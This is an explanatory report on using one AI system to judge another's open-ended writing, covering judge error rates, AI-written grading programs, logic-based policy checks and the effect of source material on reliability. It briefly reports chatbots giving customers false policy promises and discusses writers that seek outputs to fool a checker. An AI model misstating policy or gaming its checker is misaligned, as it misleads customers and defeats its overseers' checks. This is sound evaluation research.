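# Using one AI system to check another's essays, documentation and support replies

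## What does it mean to check an open-ended output?

A checker is an AI system that reads what another AI system has written and returns a verdict or a score. Companies and researchers use checkers on essays, technical documentation, replies to customers and other text that can be worded in many ways and still be right. Researchers also call a checker a judge, a grader or an autograder, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models (LLMs) that do the writing and the checking.

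Suppose a customer asks an online shop whether she can still return a pair of headphones. The shop's AI system replies, "I'm sorry the headphones weren't right for you. You can send them back for a full refund within 60 days of purchase, and I'll email you a prepaid label today." The shop's policy allows only 30 days, so the reply is wrong. Only a reader who knows the policy can tell, because the reply is polite, answers the question and contains no odd wording.

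That shop is invented, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerns much the same mistake. A chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger 90 days from the issue of a ticket to claim a reduced bereavement fare, even after travelling. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply even linked to the page with that rule. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so a language model may or may not have written the words.)

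### Text that varies and text with many right versions

People often confuse two properties of AI writing. Non-determinism means the same request produces different text on different occasions. Open-endedness means many different texts would be acceptable. Only open-endedness rules out checking a text by comparing it with a stored answer.

Language models are non-deterministic because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the text should repeat exactly, but often it does not. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80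 different texts. The company traced the variation to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so changes the rounding. After its engineers rewrote the routines to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The 1,000 texts first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are correct, but a program that compared each text with a stored "Queens" would fail the eight. That problem remains even after the engineers have removed the variation. Identical texts can also be wrong, as they would be if the shop's system promised 60 days to every customer in exactly the same words.

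Output can also vary without being open-ended. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) covers repeated runs of standard multiple-choice tests, where a model may answer B on one run and C on the next. Checking is still trivial, because each answer is a single letter that can be compared with the answer key.

The opposite combination also occurs, where a question has many acceptable answers but a model keeps giving similar ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had a model sort questions that people had put to GPT-4. It labelled 26,070 of them, about three in four, as open-ended, meaning they had no single right answer, and 8,817 as closed. The researchers then collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 of the open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.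 Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study used an undemanding baseline, answers to unrelated prompts, and they leave open whether the effect is real. The dispute makes little difference to checking, because even if a model always gives the same metaphor for time, many others are acceptable, and a stored answer with a different metaphor would be no use for judging it.

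An open-ended output can still be wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines the kind of task it studies by three conditions: an output is objectively valid or invalid, the number of possible valid outputs has no practical limit, and no efficient procedure can verify one. Writing the refund reply is such a task. The reply could explain the 30-day limit to the customer in countless ways, but it is invalid if it tells her the limit is 60 days.

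Before AI checkers, researchers handled open-ended outputs by loosening the comparison with a reference text. BLEU, a 2002 score for machine translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 score for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases the two texts share. The 60-day promise would score almost perfectly against a stored reply that differed only in the number, while a correct reply in fresh wording would score badly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called such scores ineffective for open-ended questions and popularised asking a strong model instead. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions in their MT-Bench, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged pairs of answers. Where both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included,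 the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The models are now long out of date, and later studies often prefer measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

### How a checker works

Checking begins when an ordinary program assembles a prompt. The prompt always contains the output and nearly always the request that led to it. It may also contain source material (here, the refund policy), a reference answer (an example of an acceptable reply), or a rubric (a written list of criteria).

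The instructions go around this material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, in which the model acts as an expert evaluator and rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The template has slots for the question and the response, and the model must give a step-by-step analysis before the score. A rubric can be more specific. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) has an example in which an AI agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The criteria are whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up. The 60-day reply would do well on empathy and clarity, so only the policy criterion could catch it.

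The checker then writes out its reasoning. If it has been given the policy, it might note that the reply's promise of 60 days conflicts with the 30 days the policy allows. The model writes its verdict after the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, but it does not always do so. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing checkers built at the research organisation RAND, reports that in early runs on one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently gave scores that contradicted its reasoning.

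Finally, a program extracts the verdict, which can also fail. Jain and colleagues asked models to check feedback on students' code and return the results in a fixed format. About 9.7% of the checks had no usable label because fields were missing or mismatched. The system's developers have to decide what happens to an output with no verdict, and accepting it by default can let unchecked errors through.

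Dev and colleagues treat the model, the rubric and the prompt template together as the judge system. All three affect the result, so an error rate measured for one combination may not hold for another. A question about how good a model is as a checker is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rubric and the prompt template.

A checker can score one output alone (pointwise checking) or choose the better of two (pairwise checking). Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise checking suits comparisons between two models or two drafts, but it cannot establish that the winner is good enough, because both drafts may contain the same error, such as wrongly promising 60 days.

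A gate is a check that determines whether an output is released. It must judge each output on its own, either by accepting or rejecting it or by scoring it against a pass mark. A gate can err by releasing a bad output or by blocking a good one. Raising the pass mark blocks more outputs of both kinds.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 replies from the shop's system, 800 are acceptable and 200 are not. The checker in this example wrongly fails 10% of the acceptable replies and wrongly passes 30% of the unacceptable ones, which are the error rates from an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

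| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Unacceptable replies | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table.

- The true-acceptance rate, β, is the share of acceptable replies that the checker accepts: 720 of 800, or 0.90. Statisticians call it sensitivity.
- The false-acceptance rate, α, is the share of unacceptable replies that the checker accepts: 60 of 200, or 0.30. It equals one minus what statisticians call specificity.
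- Coverage is the share of requests for which some reply goes out: 780 of 1,000, or 78%.
- The success rate is the share of replies reaching customers that are acceptable: 720 of 780, or 92.3%.

Without the gate, coverage would be 100% and the success rate 80%. The gate removed 140 bad replies but also 80 good ones, so 220 customers still need an answer. For each of them, the shop can have the system try again or pass the request to a person.

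"Positive" can mean opposite things in this research. Jain and colleagues call a valid output positive, while Dev and colleagues call a violation positive. A "false negative" in Dev and colleagues' work is therefore a violation the checker let through, which counts towards α in this report.

Filling in the table also requires someone to decide which replies are acceptable. That is easy for the refund period but may not be for tone or helpfulness. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines three benchmarks on which several people had rated each item. Depending on the benchmark, the raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of the items and low consensus on another 3% to 50%. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. When experts would disagree, α and β depend on whose opinion determines which replies count as acceptable.

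### Why an accuracy figure misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The checker in the table got 720 + 140 of its 1,000 verdicts right, so its accuracy is 86%. Many other checkers would have the same accuracy on these replies.

| Checker | β | α | Accuracy | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.62 | 86% | 90.8% | 86.3% |
| As above | 0.90 | 0.30 | 86% | 78.0% | 92.3% |
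| Strict | 0.83 | 0.02 | 86% | 66.8% | 99.4% |

The strict checker lets 4 bad replies through and the lenient one lets through 124, yet their accuracy scores give no reason to choose one over the other.

Real checkers also differ in this way. Dev and colleagues tested models on 32 records of AI agents at work, half edited to contain a violation and half to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81.3% accurate. Opus missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 compliant records, while Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. The exact rates are uncertain with so few records, but the two models clearly made different mixes of errors despite having the same accuracy.

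The judge with the higher accuracy can be the worse gate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A had an accuracy of 85% and let 20 violations through. Judge B had an accuracy of 90% and let 36 through. B's accuracy was higher because most of the responses were good, and it wrongly rejected only 69 of those, against 133 for A. But 97.5% of the responses A accepted were good, compared with 95.9% for B. A program that accepted every response would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either judge.

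Collot and colleagues instead recommend balanced accuracy, the average of β and 1 − α. It gives violations and non-violations equal weight, however rare violations are, and it puts A ahead, 0.81 to 0.75. They are concerned with using judges to measure how often models break a rule. When two models differ in that rate, the difference a judge measures is the true difference multiplied by β − α, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as β − α does.

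But a single number, such as balanced accuracy, is still not enough to judge a gate. A checker with a β of 0.70 and an α of 0.10 has the same balanced accuracy, 0.80, as the first checker in this example. On the shop's replies, it would raise the success rate from 92.3% to 96.6% but cut coverage from 78% to 58%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong promise harms the shop compared with an unanswered customer.

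A checker's accuracy and its usefulness differ most when the writer is usually right. Jain and colleagues had 14 models, ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, check feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and only about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the checkers accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (β > 0.96), but they typically also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (α > 0.75). A checker exactly at those limits would be about 91% accurate, yet it would pass 56 of every 75 invalid pieces of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model in the study.

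## Why can an ordinary program not do all the checking?

An ordinary program is cheap to run and returns the same verdict on the same text every time. An AI checker costs more and, as Jain and colleagues found, often lets errors through. The case for using one anyway rests on three premises:

1. Whether a text is acceptable depends on what it means.
2. Nobody can list the acceptable texts in advance.
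3. Deciding whether a text means the right thing takes the same understanding as writing it.

If all three claims are true, a checker has to be about as capable as the writer. But the first and third have exceptions, and the second still leaves some checking that a rule-based program can do. How much of the work a program can take over depends on these limits.

### What a program can check

Some requirements concern only the form of a text, or a single fact that a program can look up.

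| Text | A program can check | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Word count, headings, banned phrases, whether links open, whether quotations match their source word for word | Whether the argument holds, whether the sources support the claims |
| Technical documentation | Whether code samples run, whether the named functions exist, whether links open | Whether the explanation fits the code, whether a step is missing |
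| Support reply | Length, forbidden phrases, whether quoted prices match the price list | Whether the reply answers the question and applies the policy correctly to this customer |

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses further checks of this kind, including readability scores, profanity filters and a test for the right language. It makes sense to run such checks first, since a reply with the wrong price can be rejected without reading the rest.

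Even checking one fact can require understanding what a sentence means. The shop's engineers could write a program that finds any number followed by "days" and rejects the reply unless the number is 30. It would catch the 60-day promise but miss "you have two months", and it would wrongly reject "we used to allow 60 days, but the limit is now 30". The engineers can add a rule for each of these, but the next reply may use wording they did not think of. Similarly, a code sample can run without an error and still not do what the paragraph above it describes, and a link can open a page that contradicts the sentence citing it. The blog post *Automation and Validation* describes consistency checks in general as necessary and often easy to write, but not sufficient.

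The items a program can't check are often the ones readers care about most. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicted that writers will attach checklists to their documents, with each item verified by several AI models. His example lists accurate facts, consistent logic, a novel central idea and readable prose. A program can compute a readability score from the length of words and sentences, but it has no comparable measure for the other three.

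### Programs that AI models write

A program can check an answer without a list of all the correct ones. For example, a few lines of code can check any completed Sudoku grid, because the rules of Sudoku are short and exact. Rules that work for prose are harder to find, and several research groups have asked AI models to write them.

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that grade how well a passage answers a search query. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks whether the passage names the Salvation Army and whether a sentence about its founding contains 1865 or 1878. Three programs grade each passage, and the final grade is the average of their grades, rounded down. On three collections of short passages, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5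 did when it read the passages itself. On two collections of longer documents, the programs agreed with the assessors less than Sonnet did, scoring 0.39 against 0.48 and 0.51 against 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One failure concerned the query "what is cold bridging". A passage explained that anything in a wall that is not insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. The assessors gave it 2 points out of 3, and so did Claude Sonnet 5.5. The programs gave it 0, because they all searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", and the passage contained none of these phrases.

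These programs still depend on an intelligent system, which does its work earlier, when it writes them. Agreement with the assessors fell when a weaker model wrote the programs. A single program for all queries scored at least 0.2 lower than programs written for each query. The method is therefore worthwhile only when many texts answer the same question. Agichtein and colleagues put the break-even point at about 200 to 350 documents per query. A support desk that gets a different question from each customer would need a new program every time.

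Other groups have tried reusable programs that measure quality in general. Dhole and colleagues had models turn written rubrics into programs, then used the programs to choose the better of two texts. The best programs were right on 91% of pairs of arguments, against 90% for GPT-5.5 judging directly. On responses from AI assistants they scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 79%, and on health answers 53% to its 64%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for the best of nine sets of programs on each benchmark, so someone who had to choose a set beforehand could expect lower scores. The worst set scored 67% on the arguments.

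Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, combined the votes of fewer than twenty AI-written programs. Averaged over five datasets of paired answers, the combined vote chose the answer labelled as better 78.1% of the time, against 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended thinking. In two of the datasets the labels came from GPT-4, so the figures do not measure agreement with people. Adding rich formatting, such as emojis, to one of two equally good answers changed the programs' verdict 23% of the time, more often than it changed the verdict of any of the nine small AI judges in the same test. A clear advantage of the programs here is that people can read them. A coding agent found and deleted the bonus points for lists and headings, and the figure fell to 14%.

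Length, structure and vocabulary often go together with quality, so programs that measure them can be fairly good at picking the better of two texts. But they are little use for finding errors. The shop's 60-day reply and a correct 30-day reply are identical on all these measures.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of building a gate. The researchers asked 19 models to write, for each of 222 tasks, a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The tasks involve function calls, simulated work for banks and shops, and repairs to software. None involves judging prose, and they give a program much more to check, because it can inspect recorded actions or run the code. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid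 solutions (β) and 4% to 21% of the invalid ones (α). GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with a β of 0.67 and an α of 0.05.

The low α is less impressive than it looks, because many of the programs rejected everything. In the detailed records for nine of the models, such programs caused 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. One program had to recognise three office items in a shop's order, but its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another rejected nine valid solutions to a banking task because they included a harmless look-up missing from its list of permitted tools.

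The models had tested their programs before submitting them. In the cases that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the models either tried only solutions that the faulty rule happened to allow, or never got a valid solution to pass. A program that rejects everything has an α of zero, so it looks perfect when tested only on bad outputs. Developers therefore need to test a checking program on good outputs too, including ones that differ from the solution they had in mind.

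People make similar mistakes. The researchers began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original checking materials were defective. In 35 of these, a program counted skipped tests as passes.

### A model that can check but cannot write

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) provide the best evidence against the third premise in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They built a checker around an entailment model, a small neural network that estimates whether one statement follows from another but cannot write text.

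Their checker builds a graph that links the claims in an answer to sentences in the source material and to the requirements of the task. The entailment model scores these links for support, conflict and other relations. An error appears as a pattern in the graph, such as a claim that no source sentence supports. The researchers tested the checker on 390 AI-written answers in which people had marked the errors. It found 92.7% of the errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same sources, found 91.5%. The checker also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with Gemini's 7.5.

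Much of the method's success comes from the graph. When the researchers used the same entailment model to compare claims directly with source sentences, it found only 64% of the errors. Its median score for whether a claim followed from the source was 0.986 for claims with an error, only slightly lower than the 0.995 for correct claims.

The method did little better than guessing on summaries. In 200 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect summary, it flagged 96% of the incorrect summaries but also 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and as a gate it would have had a β of only 0.08. Kumar and colleagues explain that summaries paraphrase their source, and that the entailment model classifies paraphrases as unsupported. Such a checker may work for a support reply that restates a policy rule in nearly the same words, but probably not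 for an essay that draws its own conclusions from its sources.

The result shows that a system can find errors in text it could never have written, but not that an ordinary program can match the best AI checkers. The entailment model learned from examples of language and contains no hand-written rules about refunds or prices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap model from 2025, well behind the current ones. Neither checker would work well as a filter as it stands. With an average of more than five false complaints per good answer, rejecting every answer that drew a complaint would probably block most of the good ones.

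### Turning a support policy into logic

Another approach is to translate both the policy and the reply into logic and have a program compare them. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a commercial service for this. A company uploads its policy, and a language model extracts rules and variables from it. The shop's rule might become "a refund is allowed only if the number of days since purchase is at most 30". A language model also translates the chatbot's reply into statements about the same variables. A program then checks whether those statements contradict the rules, and can identify the rule they break.

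Translating a reply into logic deals with the wording problem, because "60 days" and "two months" should both become numbers above 30. But the translation requires understanding, so a language model does it. The logical check that follows is exact, but it checks only the translation. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which can pass as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The service also ignores anything unrelated to the policy, so it cannot detect off-topic replies.

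AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". At best, that figure describes how the tool treats correct responses, and a shop worried about false promises would also need to know α. Independent work gives some reason for caution about the language model's part. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that language models misread formal notation and added unstated assumptions, while the logic program stayed conservative.

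*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to test the translation. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a program checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The researchers tried this on two Texas legal codes, covering transport and wildlife. Rules that failed had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. Passing is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, since a model could make the same mistake both times.

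*Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that solve constraint problems, argues that a symbolic program should always have the final say, because even strong AI judges accept some bad outputs. The argument is good where people have already stated the problem in exact terms, but weaker for a support reply, where the program may be given the wrong problem. For example, *Automation and Validation* reports that the guarantee for formally verified software to prevent aircraft collisions held only if both aircraft flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude.

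### Is checking easier than writing?

All these methods rely on checking being easier than writing, at least for some texts. The best-known recent statement of this idea is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Wei remarks that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

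Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. A checker can use an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of tests for code. For refund replies, the shop has already written down its policy, so a checker only has to compare each reply with it. Usually, nobody has prepared anything similar for an essay on a new subject.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the broader claim that checking work is generally easier than producing it. People often base that claim on NP, a class of problems studied in computer science. The post objects that NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence about other problems. Its counterexample is that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

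The first reply under the post accepts the example but says it doesn't matter much. Someone who wants a pile of sand over 6 inches tall doesn't need instruments that can measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program they are unsure about and ask for another.

A gate can follow the same rule and reject whatever the checker cannot confirm. This protects α but worsens β, and the programs in *VerifierBench* that rejected everything are the extreme case. The rule works well when the writer can produce a version that is easy to confirm. For example, the shop's system could quote the policy clause its reply relies on. An original argument in an essay may have no such version, and then the rule blocks good essays along with bad ones.

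The post's author answered that the rule fails against an adversary. If the writer is looking for texts that will fool the checker, the checker has to handle every possible text, not just typical ones. The author added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The other side replied that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching problems, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Another commenter objected that confirming one flaw is much easier than showing that there are none.

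That last objection applies directly to a gate. The checker can reject a reply for one false sentence, but it can accept the reply only after checking every sentence. A checker that catches most errors may be good enough for a shop that can tolerate a few wrong replies in a hundred. If the shop can tolerate none, it cannot rely on the argument that checking is usually easy.

Some texts are also hard to check because nobody has said exactly what would make them good. A later LessWrong post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as believing that checking solutions is generally easy. A comment under that post gives the example of someone choosing the best fridge by their own long-term values. It attributes the difficulty of checking the choice to the fact that nobody has put the question in a form that an algorithm could answer. The question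 "Is this essay persuasive?" has the same problem. A more powerful checker would not fix it, but a rubric that defines what counts as persuasive might help.

A mathematical result also supports the sceptics. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that is shown only true statements, one after another, and must eventually decide whether a given AI system produces only true statements. They prove that this is possible only when the detector could work out exactly which set of statements is the true one, and for most collections of candidate sets it cannot. Earlier work had proved that a system in the same position can always learn to produce new true statements, so in this idealised setting writing is easier than checking. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection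 becomes possible for every such collection. The theorem does not establish how many examples that would take, but it supports the practice of collecting bad outputs as well as good ones when building a checker.

Engineers can also avoid a hard check by restricting what the writer can produce. A commenter in the LessWrong exchange mentions that most websites accept a simpler notation from visitors instead of raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. Similarly, the shop's system could leave a blank for the return period, and a program could fill it in from the policy. Nobody would then need to check that number, though a reader would still have to decide whether the sentence around it was right for this customer.

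## What must the checker be shown, and how should it be asked?

Many checkers are never given the policy that would show the shop's 60-day reply is wrong, because common judge templates have slots for the request and the response but none for the material the writer had to follow. Kumar and colleagues, whose graph-based checker appeared in the previous section, also measured how much worse an ordinary AI checker performs without this material, and which other material helps or harms its performance.

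### The same checker with and without the source

The researchers had a model check each output twice under the same instructions, once with the source material and once without. They then compared the problems it flagged with existing labels from people or programs. The outputs came from seven public datasets, which cover answers written from retrieved passages, news summaries, translations, claims about documents, question answering and dialogue, responses to precise instructions, and arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the checking, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated parts of it.

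Before the runs, the researchers wrote down 37 predictions containing 83 clauses, most with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 clauses they tested, only 32 met their threshold, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions that held were mostly simple contrasts, such as the one between checkers with and without the source. They kept the predictions in the company's private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm the dates.

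In one test case, a user asked what it costs, on average, to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. On its own, the reply looks like sensible caution, and Gemini found nothing wrong when it read the reply three times without the passages. When Gemini was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

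The clearest numbers come from a test of three models on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the models had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing would score 0.5. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Showing the document therefore made much more difference than the choice of model, even though the most expensive model costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

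With the document, Gemini wrongly rejected 15% of supported claims, down from 43%. These rates and its balanced accuracy imply that the share of unsupported claims it accepted (α) fell from about 42% to about 26%. The document helped a great deal, but a gate with these rates would still release about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

On news summaries, showing Gemini the source article helped only by reducing false alarms. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer of the errors.

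Seeing the source raised the checker's score only a little on dialogue (from 0.614 to 0.639) and hardly at all on summaries of long documents (from 0.689 to 0.700), where the checker had the evidence but apparently could not use it. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the checker found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it saw the English. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English drew the checker's attention to meaning and away from other faults. Across 49 types of error, the source tended to help most when the evidence for the error lay outside the output, and the checker did worse with the source when all the evidence was in the output.

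### Why a better model cannot replace the source

Suppose two shops receive the same customer message and send the same reply, promising a refund within 60 days. One shop allows 60 days and the other allows 30. A checker shown only the message and the reply receives identical input in both cases, so it is equally likely to accept the reply from either shop.

In the first shop the reply is right, so β = *p*. In the second it is wrong, so α = *p*. The balanced accuracy on this pair is

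(β + 1 − α) / 2 = (*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2 = 0.5.

A more capable model may have a different *p*, but the two rates remain equal. The general version of this result in information theory is the data-processing inequality. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

Checking a text for internal contradictions does not make up for a missing source. When Kumar and colleagues had the checker without a source do this, the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The wrong answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

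How well a checker does without the source depends on how much it learned about the subject in training. For example, a model trained on many return policies may have learned that 30 days is more common than 60. It could reject a reply that promises 60 days on that basis and be right more often than not, but it would also reject correct replies from shops that do allow 60 days.

### How far the checker's own knowledge goes

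*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this on questions about business and finance, along with some mathematics and reasoning questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, and the researchers split the results by whether the judge could itself answer the question. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it graded one answer at a time.

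| | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was close to useless as a judge on questions it could not answer itself, unless it saw a correct answer. Having it write its own reference answer first did not help, because that answer was wrong too. A much smaller model with an expert's reference answer could grade better than GPT-4o without one. These models are now old, and current ones can answer more of the questions, but every model gets some questions wrong.

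*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that, on tasks with a single right answer, a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself and then compare its solution with the one it was given. Such a judge will tend to accept an error that it would have made too.

Other experiments found that judges without a reference answer are usually too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the reversals generally matched human labels. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two small open models on 4,530 answers to quantitative questions about solar-cell materials and found that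 they could not reliably separate right from wrong without the reference answer. Removing it made a bigger difference than changing the model.

A checker's beliefs can also make it too strict. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, Gemini wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it saw the question too. They suggest that the question prompted the model to form its own idea of the answer and then to reject anything different. (The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.)

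The checker's own knowledge is of very little use for the refund reply. It may be enough to check a statement about consumer law or how headphones work, but it can't be expected to include this shop's return period, the date of this customer's order or a rule the shop changed last week.

### Which source material, and how much of it

The material given to the checker has to be what the writer was supposed to use. Kumar and colleagues gave the checker passages for a different question, similar in length and kind. It made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer with these passages, 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. It caught more of the real errors with the wrong passages than with none, but mainly because it flagged more of everything. So if a support system looks up the wrong policy page, its checker could do worse than with no page.

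Extra material did less damage as long as the right passages were included. Adding two to ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors the checker found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The checker also needed only a small part of the source to find most errors. For each claim in an answer, the researchers selected the three closest source sentences, which together made up 11% of the source. With only these sentences, the checker found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. But false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When the checker got everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled.

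These recall figures depend on a small language model's judgement of whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. In an earlier comparison, this method put the share of errors found at 65% without the source and 91% with it. A method based on overlapping quotations gave 95% and 92%, because it credited the checker for quoting a faulty passage even if the complaint was about something else. The results for the 1,100 labelled claims did not require matching complaints to errors.

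Selecting the relevant sentences worked better than rewriting the source. When the checker had to restate a long document before judging a summary of it, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. A shop with a long policy should probably give the checker the relevant clauses word for word instead of a model's summary of them. The selection has to include exceptions, such as the clause about opened headphones, which may not be among the sentences most similar to "you can return them within 30 days".

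### When a reference answer helps

Many teams already have examples of good output and could show the checker one of these instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues found that this worked very well on short factual questions with one right answer. Their checker had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background text, and 0.645 with only the question and the answer being checked. The last score is a low baseline, since the checker scored 0.790 when it saw the answer without the question. Some of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct short answer repeats the reference almost word for word.

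On news summaries, a reference did harm.

| What the checker saw with the summary | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 |
| A reference summary written by a person | 0.552 |
| The article | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 |

When the checker was shown a reference summary as well as the article, it flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. Accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the checker seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article confirmed them. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but all the runs used the same dataset and model.

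*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a similar split with a different kind of judge. It tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any reasoning. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, a reference written by GPT-5.6 raised the accuracy of four of the strongest models by 7 to 13 percentage points. On RewardBench 2, which has a wider range of requests, the same four models scored 1 to 8 points lower with the reference method than when they simply chose the best response.

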